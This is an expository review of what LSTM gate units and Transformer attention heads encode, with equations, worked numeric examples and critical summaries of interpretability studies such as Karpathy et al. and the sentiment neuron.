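# Gate units in LSTM networks and attention heads in Transformers: what each is known to encode

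## LSTM gates and attention heads: what they compute and how they are studied

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and Transformers are neural networks for sequences such as text, speech or music. An LSTM processes the sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Its gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control what enters the memory, what stays there and what the rest of the network receives from it. A Transformer processes all positions in parallel, without a running memory of this kind, and its attention heads copy information from one position to another. Both learn from data, and nobody assigns a job to a particular gate or head in advance, so researchers have to study trained networks to find out what each one encodes.

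Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the LSTM to fix a training problem. A recurrent network learns by passing an error signal backwards through the steps of the sequence. In older designs, each step multiplied that signal by some factor, so over many steps it either grew very large or shrank to almost nothing. The LSTM unit stores a number that feeds back into itself with a fixed weight of 1, which leaves the error signal unchanged, and two gates control what enters and leaves the store. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) added the forget gate because, on continuous input with no marked endings at which to reset the network, the stored number can grow until the network breaks down. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a translation model without recurrence whose positions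 exchange information only through attention.

### One LSTM unit

An LSTM layer consists of many LSTM units, and every unit goes through the same update at each step. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the list of numbers that represents the current word, and $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ the hidden activations of all the units in the layer after the previous word. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, give the standard equations for a whole layer at once. For a single unit they read:

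$$f_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_f \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{u}_f \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_o \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{u}_o \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{u}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + b_c) \quad \text{(candidate value)}$$

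$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t \quad \text{(cell)}$$

$$h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(hidden activation)}$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{u}$ and $b$ are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An input of 3 gives about 0.95, 0 gives 0.5, and −3 gives about 0.05. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

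The forget gate sets the fraction of the old cell value that is kept at the current step. Despite its name, a forget gate near 1 means that the unit keeps nearly all of the old value. The input gate sets how much of the candidate value is added to the cell. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it because, without one, the same incoming weight would have two conflicting jobs, storing an important input and protecting the stored value from later irrelevant inputs. The output gate sets how much of the cell the other units and the next layer receive. It does not change the cell, so a unit can hold a value through a long phrase while passing on almost none of it.

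Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, describe the gates as roughly binary switches that update the cell, reset it or reveal it. Gate values vary smoothly between 0 and 1 to allow gradient-based training. Karpathy et al. count a gate as saturated when its value is below 0.1 or above 0.9, thresholds that other researchers have adopted. Saturated forget gates can still differ widely in how long they retain information. A cell loses half its value in about seven steps when its forget gate is at 0.91, but in about 69 steps at 0.99.

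All four squashed sums include $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$, the hidden activations of the entire layer. One unit's gates can therefore respond to other units' outputs, so fully describing a gate requires identifying the units that drive it. In some versions, the gates also receive input directly from the cells through peephole connections. The equations above omit these connections, which are part of the "vanilla" LSTM in *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016).

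### Gate, cell and unit

An LSTM unit is one coordinate of the layer, including everything the six equations above compute for that coordinate. A gate unit is a single forget, input or output gate value within an LSTM unit. The cell is the single stored number $c_t$. Few papers follow this terminology, and some use the same word for different parts.

| Part | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber | Karpathy and colleagues | Levy and colleagues | Greff and colleagues |
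|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM unit | memory cell | cell | no separate name | LSTM block |
| Cell | internal state | memory cell | memory cell | cell |
| Candidate value | squashed net input | $g$ | content layer | block input |
| Hidden activation | cell output | hidden state | output | block output |
| Gate unit | gate unit | gate | gate | gate |

"Memory cell" meant the whole apparatus in 1997 but now usually means the stored number. "Neuron" is even less clear, because it has no settled meaning in an LSTM. For example, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes a study "at the single neuron level" and in the next sentence calls what it found "number units".

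A cell's value does not determine what its gates are doing. Suppose a cell stays at 0.7 through a ten-word phrase. Its forget gate may be near 1 and its input gate near 0, in which case the unit is storing the value. Or its forget gate may be near 0 while its input gate lets in a new candidate of about 0.7 at every word, in which case the unit is recomputing the value each time from the current input and hidden activations. A plot of the cell would look the same in both cases. Likewise, a forget gate at 0.95 shows that the unit is keeping information, but not what that information is.

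### A worked example: "the boys near the car"

English verbs agree with their subjects, so a language model that has read "the boys near the car" should predict "are" and not "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Linguists call a noun like "car" an attractor. In the following example, whose numbers are all invented, one LSTM unit has a positive cell value for a plural subject and a negative value for a singular one. After the first "the", the cell holds 0.2, left over from earlier text.

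| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell after the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 |
| near | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 0.69 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.66 |
| car | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.8 | 0.95 × 0.66 + 0.05 × (−0.8) ≈ 0.59 |

At "boys", the low forget gate removes nearly all of the leftover 0.2, and the high input gate writes the plural value. The forget gate then stays high, so the cell loses only 5% of its value per word. The word "car" produces a strong singular candidate, −0.8, but the input gate multiplies it by 0.05, so it lowers the cell by only 0.04 and the plural signal remains.

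With different gates, the cell would have lost the plural. If the unit had treated "car" as it treated "boys", with a forget gate of 0.05 and an input gate of 0.9, the cell would have ended at about −0.69, which is clearly singular. With forget gates of 0.5 over the last three words, it would have ended near 0.05, which carries almost no information about number. The candidate values are identical in all three cases, so only the gates account for the difference.

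How much passes through a gate depends on the value being gated as well as on how open the gate is. In the row for "near", the input gate is 0.3, six times its value at "car", but nothing enters the cell because the candidate is 0.

The choice of verb also depends on the output gate. If the gate is 0.1 at "near" and 0.9 at "car", the last word before the verb, the hidden activation is 0.1 × tanh(0.69) ≈ 0.06 at "near" and 0.9 × tanh(0.59) ≈ 0.48 at "car". The rest of the network therefore receives about eight times as much at "car", even though the stored value is larger at "near".

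### One attention head

A Transformer keeps a running vector at each position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$\mathbf{q}_i = W_Q \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \mathbf{k}_i = W_K \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \mathbf{v}_i = W_V \mathbf{x}_i$$

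It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every permitted position $j$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} \mathbf{v}_j$$

The fraction on the left is the softmax function, and the table of all the weights $A_{ij}$ is the attention pattern. In a model that predicts the next word, position $i$ can use information only from itself and earlier positions, which Vaswani and colleagues enforce by setting the other scores to minus infinity before the softmax. They divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large. Large scores push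 the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish, which slows learning. Their base model had 512 numbers in each residual-stream vector and eight heads per attention layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers.

In the same phrase, again with invented numbers, suppose the scaled scores at "car" are 3 for "boys", 1 for "car" itself and 0 for each of the other three words. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1 for each of the other three. Dividing by their sum, 25.8, gives weights of 0.78 for "boys", 0.11 for "car" and 0.04 for each remaining word. If one coordinate of the value vector is 0.8 at "boys", −0.8 at "car" and 0 elsewhere, the weighted sum is about 0.54. The plural signal has reached the last word before the verb in a single step, and this head did not need to store anything at "near" or "the". In the LSTM, the signal had to pass through a forget gate at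 each word in between. Levy and colleagues show, by unrolling the update, that an LSTM's cell also amounts to a weighted sum over earlier words, but with weights produced by gates.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits an attention head's work into two parts that can be studied separately. The query and key matrices produce the attention pattern, which determines which positions the head copies from and in what proportions. The value and output matrices determine what it copies: $W_V$ selects information from the source position's residual stream, and $W_O$ sets the form in which that information enters the destination's residual stream. The paper supports this separation with a thought experiment in which a Transformer with only attention layers is run once to record its attention patterns, then run again with those patterns frozen.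 In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the input words, if one ignores layer normalisation (a rescaling step), as the paper does.

The split can cause prediction errors. For example, a head might attend from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep", raising the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Because what the head copies depends only on the source word, it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in one-layer models.

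They also show that researchers can examine heads one at a time. Vaswani and colleagues join the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix, which is algebraically the same as each head adding its own output to the residual stream.

### Four methods for looking inside

Visualisation is the simplest method. The researcher runs the network on a text and plots an internal value next to each word or character. Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1, so their well-known pictures show cells, and they report on gates in separate statistics. For a Transformer, the usual plot is the attention pattern. Vaswani and colleagues reported from such plots of their own model that heads clearly learn different tasks, many of them apparently related to sentence structure. These plots help researchers form hypotheses,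 but they cover only the examples someone chose to look at, and attention plots leave out half of the head, the value and output matrices. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, add that inspecting single cells misses features spread over several cells, as well as cells that encode several features at once.

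Their alternative was the diagnostic classifier, a small model that learns to predict some property from a network's internal activations. They trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell, to solve arithmetic expressions spelled out in words, such as "( five minus ( ( two minus three ) plus seven ) )". A network could finish each bracket before combining it with the rest, in which case it should hold −1 after the word "three", or it could keep a running total for the whole expression, in which case it should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict both quantities from the GRU's hidden state at every word. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket results. The fit was poor for expressions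 that nest to the right, so the running total describes the network only approximately.

A classifier's high accuracy shows that the information is present in a form it can extract, but the network may never use that information. Hupkes and colleagues therefore claim more than the method allows when they take high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the property. In the example of the boys, a classifier could read "plural" off the cell at "near", even though the nearly closed output gate lets little of that information reach the rest of the network.

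They raise a problem specific to gates. The hidden layer of their GRU feeds directly into a linear output, so a linear classifier is a reasonable test of what information the network can use from that layer. A gate affects the network only after a multiplication and a non-linear function, so a classifier for gates may need to be more complex. But a more complex classifier may itself compute a property that the network never computed.

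Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a component. The experimenter fixes one activation in a trained network, usually at zero or at its average over many texts, and measures what the network can no longer do. If the network then gets the verb wrong after "the boys near the car", it was relying on that activation, though the choice of replacement value matters, since setting a gate to zero shuts it. An extreme value can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal running, and the errors then reflect the disturbance as much as the lost information. Ablating a component that matters may also cause no visible loss, because another component compensates. Elhage and colleagues note a related problem when reading weights, which is that a head may have a weight of zero for some word pair only because another head already does the same job.

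Some studies called ablations instead remove a part from the design and train a new network. Greff and colleagues compared the vanilla LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs. They removed a gate by fixing it at 1, permanently open, and found that the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh in the last equation) were the most critical parts. Such results show what an architecture needs to learn a task, but not what any given forget gate encodes, because the retrained network can organise itself differently. Karpathy and colleagues made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the study, which measured only overall test performance.

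Gradient attribution estimates how much an internal activation contributes to an output, such as the score for "are", without intervening on the network. It computes how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly, and often multiplies that gradient by the activation. One backward pass covers every gate and head, so the method scales far better than ablating them one at a time. But because the gradient describes only small changes around the current state, it may not predict the effect of a large change such as switching a gate off.

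Gates cause two further problems for gradient-based scores, and the worked example shows both. The backward equations that Greff and colleagues give contain the slope of the sigmoid, which for a gate value $f$ equals $f(1-f)$. That is 0.25 for a half-open gate, 0.0475 at 0.95 and about 0.01 at 0.99. If the gradient is measured at the gate's input, before the sigmoid, the most firmly open gates therefore get the smallest scores, even when the memory depends on them entirely. Measuring it at the gate's output avoids this problem but still counts the same signal more than once. The forget gates at "near", "the" and "car" each get a score of about 0.63 for the final cell value, because closing any one of them would lose the whole plural signal. The three scores add up to about 1.88, three times the signal that got through.

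## Character-level LSTMs: cells for quotes and brackets, and how often gates saturate

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of a text, then examined what the networks had stored. The networks received one character at a time, without a word list or labels for quotations or brackets, so anything they tracked about these came from the text. One text was Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of almost plain English. The other was the Linux kernel source code, about 6.2 million characters, where brackets, comments and indentation follow strict rules.

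For each text they trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks without gates, in one, two or three layers. The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 units. They sized the other networks to match each of these in number of weights, which ranged from roughly 50,000 to 1.3 million. Two layers did better than one, a third helped only sometimes, and both gated designs clearly beat the plain one.

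### Cells picked out by eye

Several cells in the best LSTMs were easy to interpret. One effectively tracked position in the line, with a value that started high and fell slowly with each character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside the parentheses after an "if", or inside strings and comments. The value of another rose with the depth of the code's indentation.

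These are all cells, not gates, and Karpathy and colleagues found them by inspection. They do not report what share of cells had a clear interpretation, they did not ablate any cells, and they do not show what the gates of the quote cell or the line cell were doing. They did show that such cells exist in networks trained by ordinary means on real text. This was useful to establish because, although anyone can set weights by hand to make a cell track quotation marks, it was not clear that training would produce such weights.

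The networks' predictions are consistent with the pictures. In *War and Peace* a line break comes about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted it much better than a 20-gram model, which uses counts of what followed the previous 20 characters. On the kernel code, the LSTM was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was less than 20 characters back. Its advantage grew for distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. These comparisons test the whole network, so they show that it uses long-range information, but not that it gets that information from the cells in the pictures.

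Later summaries have described this result imprecisely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a 2021 survey, lists it as "neurons" that learn a word's position in the sentence. The original finding was a cell whose stored value tracks a character's position in a line.

### How a cell held a quotation for 230 characters

During training, Karpathy and colleagues passed the error signal back through only 100 characters, so the network was never directly rewarded for linking a character to something further back. Yet one quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. They guessed that such cells first develop on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalize to longer ones. Some indirect support came from the LSTM's predictions, which early in training resembled those of a network that sees only the last character, then those of networks that see the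 last two, three and four.

Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, give a reason to expect this and a controlled experiment that bears on it. The usual account of the LSTM is that a forget gate near 1 lets the error signal travel back a long way. But training has to produce that forget gate in the first place, and the signal that trains it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_t}\, c_{t-1}$$

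where $L$ is the error at the end of the sequence. The first factor has to travel back from the end to step $t$, through all the later gates. If those gates still sit around 0.5, as they might early in training, the part of the signal that runs along the cell itself shrinks by half at every step, and after 100 steps almost nothing is left. Short dependencies avoid the problem because the signal has only a few steps to cross. And since the gate weights are the same at every position, whatever the gates learn on short gaps also applies on long ones.

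Fan and colleagues used made-up sequences in which two informative tokens decide the label and the rest are filler. The two tokens are drawn either from {0, 1} or from {2, 3}, and each set has one label for equal tokens and another for different ones. In hard sequences the informative tokens are at the two ends, and in easy sequences both are within the last ten positions. LSTMs and GRUs with ten units, trained only on hard sequences, dropped to about 50% accuracy as the sequences grew longer, which is the score for recognising the set and guessing whether the tokens match. When 20% of the training sequences were easy, the same networks scored about 90% or more on average on tests containing only hard sequences. Plain recurrent networks stayed near 50% on long sequences either way. When only one of the two sets had easy examples, accuracy also rose on the other set, but by less.

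This is good evidence that a gated network can learn from short examples to remember over long gaps. It is weaker evidence about the quote cell, because the networks were tiny, the sequences were artificial, and the experiments measured accuracy rather than the behavior of individual cells.

If nothing refreshes the cell, it keeps half its value over 230 characters only when the forget gate averages about 0.997. At 0.95, which still counts as saturated, less than a hundred-thousandth would be left. The quote cell's gate may have averaged around 0.997 or higher, or the cell may have added to its value along the way. We can't tell which from the picture, partly because it shows $\tanh(c)$, which flattens large values. A cell that decays from 4 to 2 has lost half its content, but its plotted value only falls from 0.999 to 0.964.

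### How often the gates saturate

In the same study, Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often gates saturate. They ran a three-layer LSTM over test text and recorded the share of the time each gate was below 0.1 (left-saturated) and the share of the time it was above 0.9 (right-saturated). They plotted each gate as a dot, with the right-saturated share on the horizontal axis and the left-saturated share on the vertical axis. The two shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the dots fall within a triangle. Gates that are almost always near 1 appear at the bottom right, those almost always near 0 at the top left, and those usually in between near the origin.

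Several forget gates were open nearly all the time, so their cells added new content while losing almost nothing they already held. Karpathy and colleagues describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was shut nearly all the time, so no cell worked in a purely feed-forward way, wiping its memory at every character and using only the new input. No output gate was consistently open or shut, so every cell was visible to the rest of the network some of the time and at least partly hidden at other times.

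Gates in the second and third layers spent much of their time near 0 or near 1, while gates in the first layer mostly took intermediate values. Karpathy and colleagues saw this difference in all their models and say they struggle to explain it.

### Reading a role off a saturation plot

A saturation plot gives a fair idea of what a gate could be doing. A cell whose forget gate is below 0.1 at every character cannot store information for long, so the absence of such cells is informative. The plot also covers every gate in the network, which avoids the selection bias of showing only a few striking cells.

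The saturation plot does not show when a gate opens or closes. For example, a cell that tracks position in the line might reset at every line break, about every 70 characters. Its forget gate might be above 0.9 for 69 of those characters and below 0.1 for the other one. The gate would then be near 1 about 98.6% of the time and appear in the bottom right corner, almost on top of a gate that never resets its cell. A gate that closed at random for one character in 70 would appear at the same point as the line-position gate.

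Whether a cell acts as an integrator depends on its input gate as well as its forget gate. When the forget gate is near 1, the cell holds a constant if the input gate is near 0 and keeps a running total if the input gate is open. The plots treat the three kinds of gate separately, so they cannot show which combination a given unit had at a given character.

Some LSTM-style memories end up with forget gates well below 1. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports forget gates that averaged only 0.18 to 0.31, with fewer than 6% of values above 0.95. The models were Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and carry a gated cell from one repeat to the next, and their training did not require recall. The integrators in the character models are therefore better seen as something those networks learned for text than as a standard feature of gated memory.

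Averaging over gates also loses information. *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models* (2026) tests whether the average forget-gate value tracks how strongly a new observation should change a forecast, as one might hope of a gate that balances old information against new. Across 18 configurations of LSTMs and GRUs, the correlation was about zero. A linear diagnostic classifier that read all 32 gates separately recovered the quantity well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 on unseen sequences. The information was in the pattern across the gates, and averaging cancelled it out. This doesn't refute the results of Karpathy and colleagues, who averaged each gate over time rather than averaging across gates, but it is a reason for caution about inferring a role from any single summary number.

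### The same plot for a GRU, on text and on arithmetic

In a GRU the hidden state is both the memory and the output. For one unit, the update that Hupkes and colleagues use comes to

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{u} \cdot (\mathbf{r}_t \odot \mathbf{h}_{t-1}) + b), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t + z_t\,h_{t-1}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gates $\mathbf{r}_t$, one per unit, set how much of each unit's old state goes into the candidate, and the update gate $z_t$ sets how much of this unit's old state survives. In this version an update gate near 1 means "keep". Karpathy and colleagues define it the other way round, so that near 1 means "replace", and a dot in the same corner of the two papers' plots has opposite meanings.

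In the GRU that Karpathy and colleagues trained on text, first-layer reset gates were almost never above 0.9 and first-layer update gates were rarely below 0.1. They interpret this as a sign that the layer is purely feed-forward and barely uses its previous state. The gate values don't establish that, because a gate that is rarely above 0.9 may still sit at 0.5. A unit with both gates at 0.5 keeps half its old state directly and lets more of it in through the candidate state.

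Hupkes and colleagues plotted gate saturation in the 15-unit GRU from their arithmetic task, separately for expressions of different lengths. The longest had nine numbers, or 33 symbols counting operators and brackets. Most update gates lay on one of the two axes, meaning that each saturated near 0 or near 1 but hardly ever both, so few switched between fully keeping and fully replacing the unit's previous value. Some units acted as memory for a substantial part of the time. A few update gates spent more time near 1 as the expressions got longer, and the behaviour of one reset gate also seemed to depend on length. Several reset gates were often near 0, which they call "feedforward-mode".

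They write only that such statistics "might indicate" roles, and their feed-forward case shows why. A unit is feed-forward, meaning it ignores its past, only when its update gate and reset gate are both near 0 at the same step. If each gate is near 0 half the time, both could be near 0 together on half the steps or on none, and the plots would look the same.

Their plots of the hidden state have a similar gap. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the running calculation switched from adding to subtracting, so they seem to track the current operation. But the output layer barely used the twelfth unit. That unit may have influenced other units through the recurrent connections, or it may have had no function, and we can't tell which from its activity alone.

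### Units that mark the ends of words

Later work on character models studied words rather than lines and brackets. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on seven million characters of English Wikipedia, including spaces. They collected the five contexts that most strongly activated each hidden unit and found a recognizable pattern in about 40 units. One unit responded to closing punctuation, and another was most active just before the suffix "-ion" and its variants, for instance after "introdu".

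The unit that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez studied most peaked at the ends of words and of smaller pieces, such as "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly". They conclude that it more probably signals the end of a familiar string than predicts the next space. Its activation had a correlation of just 0.08 with the probability that the model gave to a following space, and it did not peak at a closing bracket, where a space is likely.

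They also trained a second network to split words into morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) from the model's internal states. Its F1 score, which combines missed boundaries and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, was 68.9 when the first part could stand as a word, as in "drink+ing", and 27.6 when it could not, as in "dis+like". So the model seems to have applied what it learned about where words end to boundaries inside words.

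Spaces had marked the word boundaries for that model, so Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, trained LSTMs on English, German and Italian Wikipedia with all whitespace deleted. They measured how strongly each hidden unit correlated with the ends of words, and very few units had a high correlation. For the best unit in each language, they trained a classifier with a single parameter, a threshold on that unit's activation, and compared it with a classifier that used the whole hidden layer. They tested both on words that were not in the classifiers' training data, and guessing would score 50%.

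| Language | Best unit's correlation with word ends | Accuracy, that unit alone | Accuracy, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 0.69 | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 0.57 | 75.5% | 82.9% |

In German, the unit often mistakenly ran together common sequences such as "bis zu" ("up to") and cut off "haupt" ("main") inside compounds like "Hauptstadt" ("capital"). Hahn and Baroni therefore describe it as tracking salient linguistic boundaries of several sizes, most commonly those of words.

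They also admit in a footnote that an early version of the analysis missed these units entirely because they had used an arbitrary correlation cut-off of 0.70. Whether researchers find a boundary unit in a network can depend on the cut-off they choose.

Both studies measured hidden activations, and neither reports what the gates of a boundary unit do. A peak at the end of a word could therefore come from new content entering the cell or from an output gate opening on content already there. Hahn and Baroni also trained plain recurrent networks for comparison, and the best units in those networks had weaker correlations, 0.40 to 0.46. Gates may help a network dedicate a unit to one task, but the plain networks were also worse language models overall, which could explain the difference equally well.

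Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, tried to avoid choosing units by guessing what they encode. They took single LSTM units out of trained networks, fed each one a sudden step and a sine wave, and recorded how strongly and how quickly its output responded. In a 64-unit network that classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel, about 20 units settled quickly and about ten slowly, and their order from fast to slow roughly matched how they behaved on a real digit. The method treats every unit alike, but it measures the unit's output without separating the gates. A unit taken out of its network also no longer receives the other units' activations, which normally help to set its gates.

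### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit in an LSTM tracks whether a review is positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input rescales the previous hidden activations before they reach the gates. They then froze the network, ran it over labelled reviews, and trained a simple classifier on the $\tanh$ of the final cell states. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on one cell classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096.

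Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network generated text. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, though the negative ones sometimes contained a positive sentence. This is stronger evidence than the classifier because it shows that the unit affects what the network writes. It is unclear whether they fixed the cell or the hidden activation, since the classification used cells but they call the fixed value the "sentiment hidden state".

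OpenAI's post on the same result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, adds that it was weaker on long documents and on text unlike reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the unit was. Using the released weights, they trained classifiers on all the cells, on all but the sentiment cell, and on the sentiment cell alone.

| Cells given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Short film reviews | Product reviews | IMDB |
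|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment cell | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment cell only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment cell lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on the Treebank accuracy rose slightly. Most of 1,000 random sets of 100 cells also beat the sentiment cell on its own. So the other cells hold plenty of information about sentiment, which undercuts the suggestion by Radford and colleagues that nearly all of it was in a single cell. They based that suggestion on IMDB, where the single cell comes closest to the accuracy of the full set.

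Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and trained a new classifier, but the language model still ran with the unit in place. Their result therefore concerns redundancy among the classifier's inputs and does not show that the language model can do without the unit. It is compatible with the generation experiment, in which the unit changed the network's behaviour.

They found a second weakness in the final cells. Adding the single word "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank example cut accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, while classifiers that used the average of the cells over the whole text went from 88.03% to 89.13%. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one extra word had little effect, but ten cut accuracy to 50.30%. The final cells evidently depend heavily on the last words. Neither study looked at the gates, so they don't show whether the forget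 gates drop the earlier sentiment at that point or the input gates write over it.

Radford and colleagues conjecture that training favors giving sentiment its own coordinate because a gate multiplies one coordinate at a time, so a separate coordinate lets the network keep or drop sentiment independently of everything else. Later work on large language models fits this loosely. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space, in general a mixture of many coordinates, mostly captures sentiment in those models, and that a small subset of attention heads and neurons work with it. Neither study varied the gating while holding the rest of the network fixed, which a test of the conjecture would require.

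## Grammar and phoneme boundaries read from gate activations

Karpathy and colleagues counted how often gates saturate but did not connect any gate to particular words. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) made that connection in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*. They trained LSTM language models with 64 units and peephole connections on text in 16 languages, including English, French, Hindi and Chinese. For every word, they recorded the activations of the hidden state, the cells and all three kinds of gate, then looked for grammatical patterns in each.

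### Two gate units that respond to determiners

To see what a single unit responds to, Qian and colleagues drew the model's vocabulary as a map with similar words close together. The more strongly a word activated the unit, the larger and more solid it appeared. The forget gate of unit 18 in the French model responded to determiners (words such as "the" and "a"), as did the input gate of unit 54 in the Portuguese model.

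Although both gates respond to determiners, the French one would preserve its unit's old cell value, while the Portuguese one would let in new content. Whether each effect matters depends on the units' cell and candidate values, which Qian and colleagues do not report. They also did not ablate either gate.

Their map also favours determiners somewhat, because the size of each word depends on its frequency as well as the unit's response. Very common words therefore look large even at ordinary activation. The shading partly corrects for this because it depends only on activation.

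Qian and colleagues give more examples from the hidden activations. Unit 30 of the English model responded strongly to words such as "a", even when they shuffled the words of the sentence, so it seems to respond to the word itself and not to its place in a structure. Hidden activation 35 seems more related to grammar. It was active when a preposition introduced a phrase, as in "lives in the central area", and inactive when the preposition belonged to the verb before it, as in "give him up". They report a similar pattern in gates but do not identify a gate unit that shows it, and they found no interpretable pattern in many units.

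### Which parts predict a word's grammar

Qian and colleagues next trained diagnostic classifiers on all 64 values from each part of the LSTM, one part at a time. Each classifier predicted a property of the word the network had just processed, such as its part of speech, syntactic role, case or gender. The researchers trained the classifiers on 90% of the words and tested them on the rest. The input and forget gates generally gave better results than the output gates, and the cells generally gave the worst.

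Qian and colleagues conclude that gates encode more linguistic knowledge than cells. But their test covers only the current word, and every gate takes that word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) as a direct input. The embeddings came from an earlier model trained on Wikipedia, and such embeddings usually carry a good deal of information about part of speech. A classifier may therefore be recovering from the gates information that was already in the input, and the comparison has no result for the embeddings alone.

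Two of their other results suggest that the embeddings are not the whole explanation. Classifiers predicted part of speech poorly from the activations of an LSTM trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, even though it had the same embeddings and number of units. They did well with a character-level language model when given its activations at the last character of each word. The network's training task evidently affects how much grammar a classifier can find in it.

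### Sentence length and syntactic depth

The cells did better than the gates on one property, the number of words so far. In the English model, the value of cell 21 followed the length of the sentence, and some cells in the models for the other languages also correlated strongly with length. No gate or hidden activation did, although the count was available to the gates through peephole connections, which gave each gate the value of its own cell.

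*LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) reports a similar result for a 100-unit LSTM that had to remember the middle item of a 300-item sequence. Together, the cells predicted the position in the sequence almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Two units rose steadily until the middle item arrived, then dropped to nearly 0.

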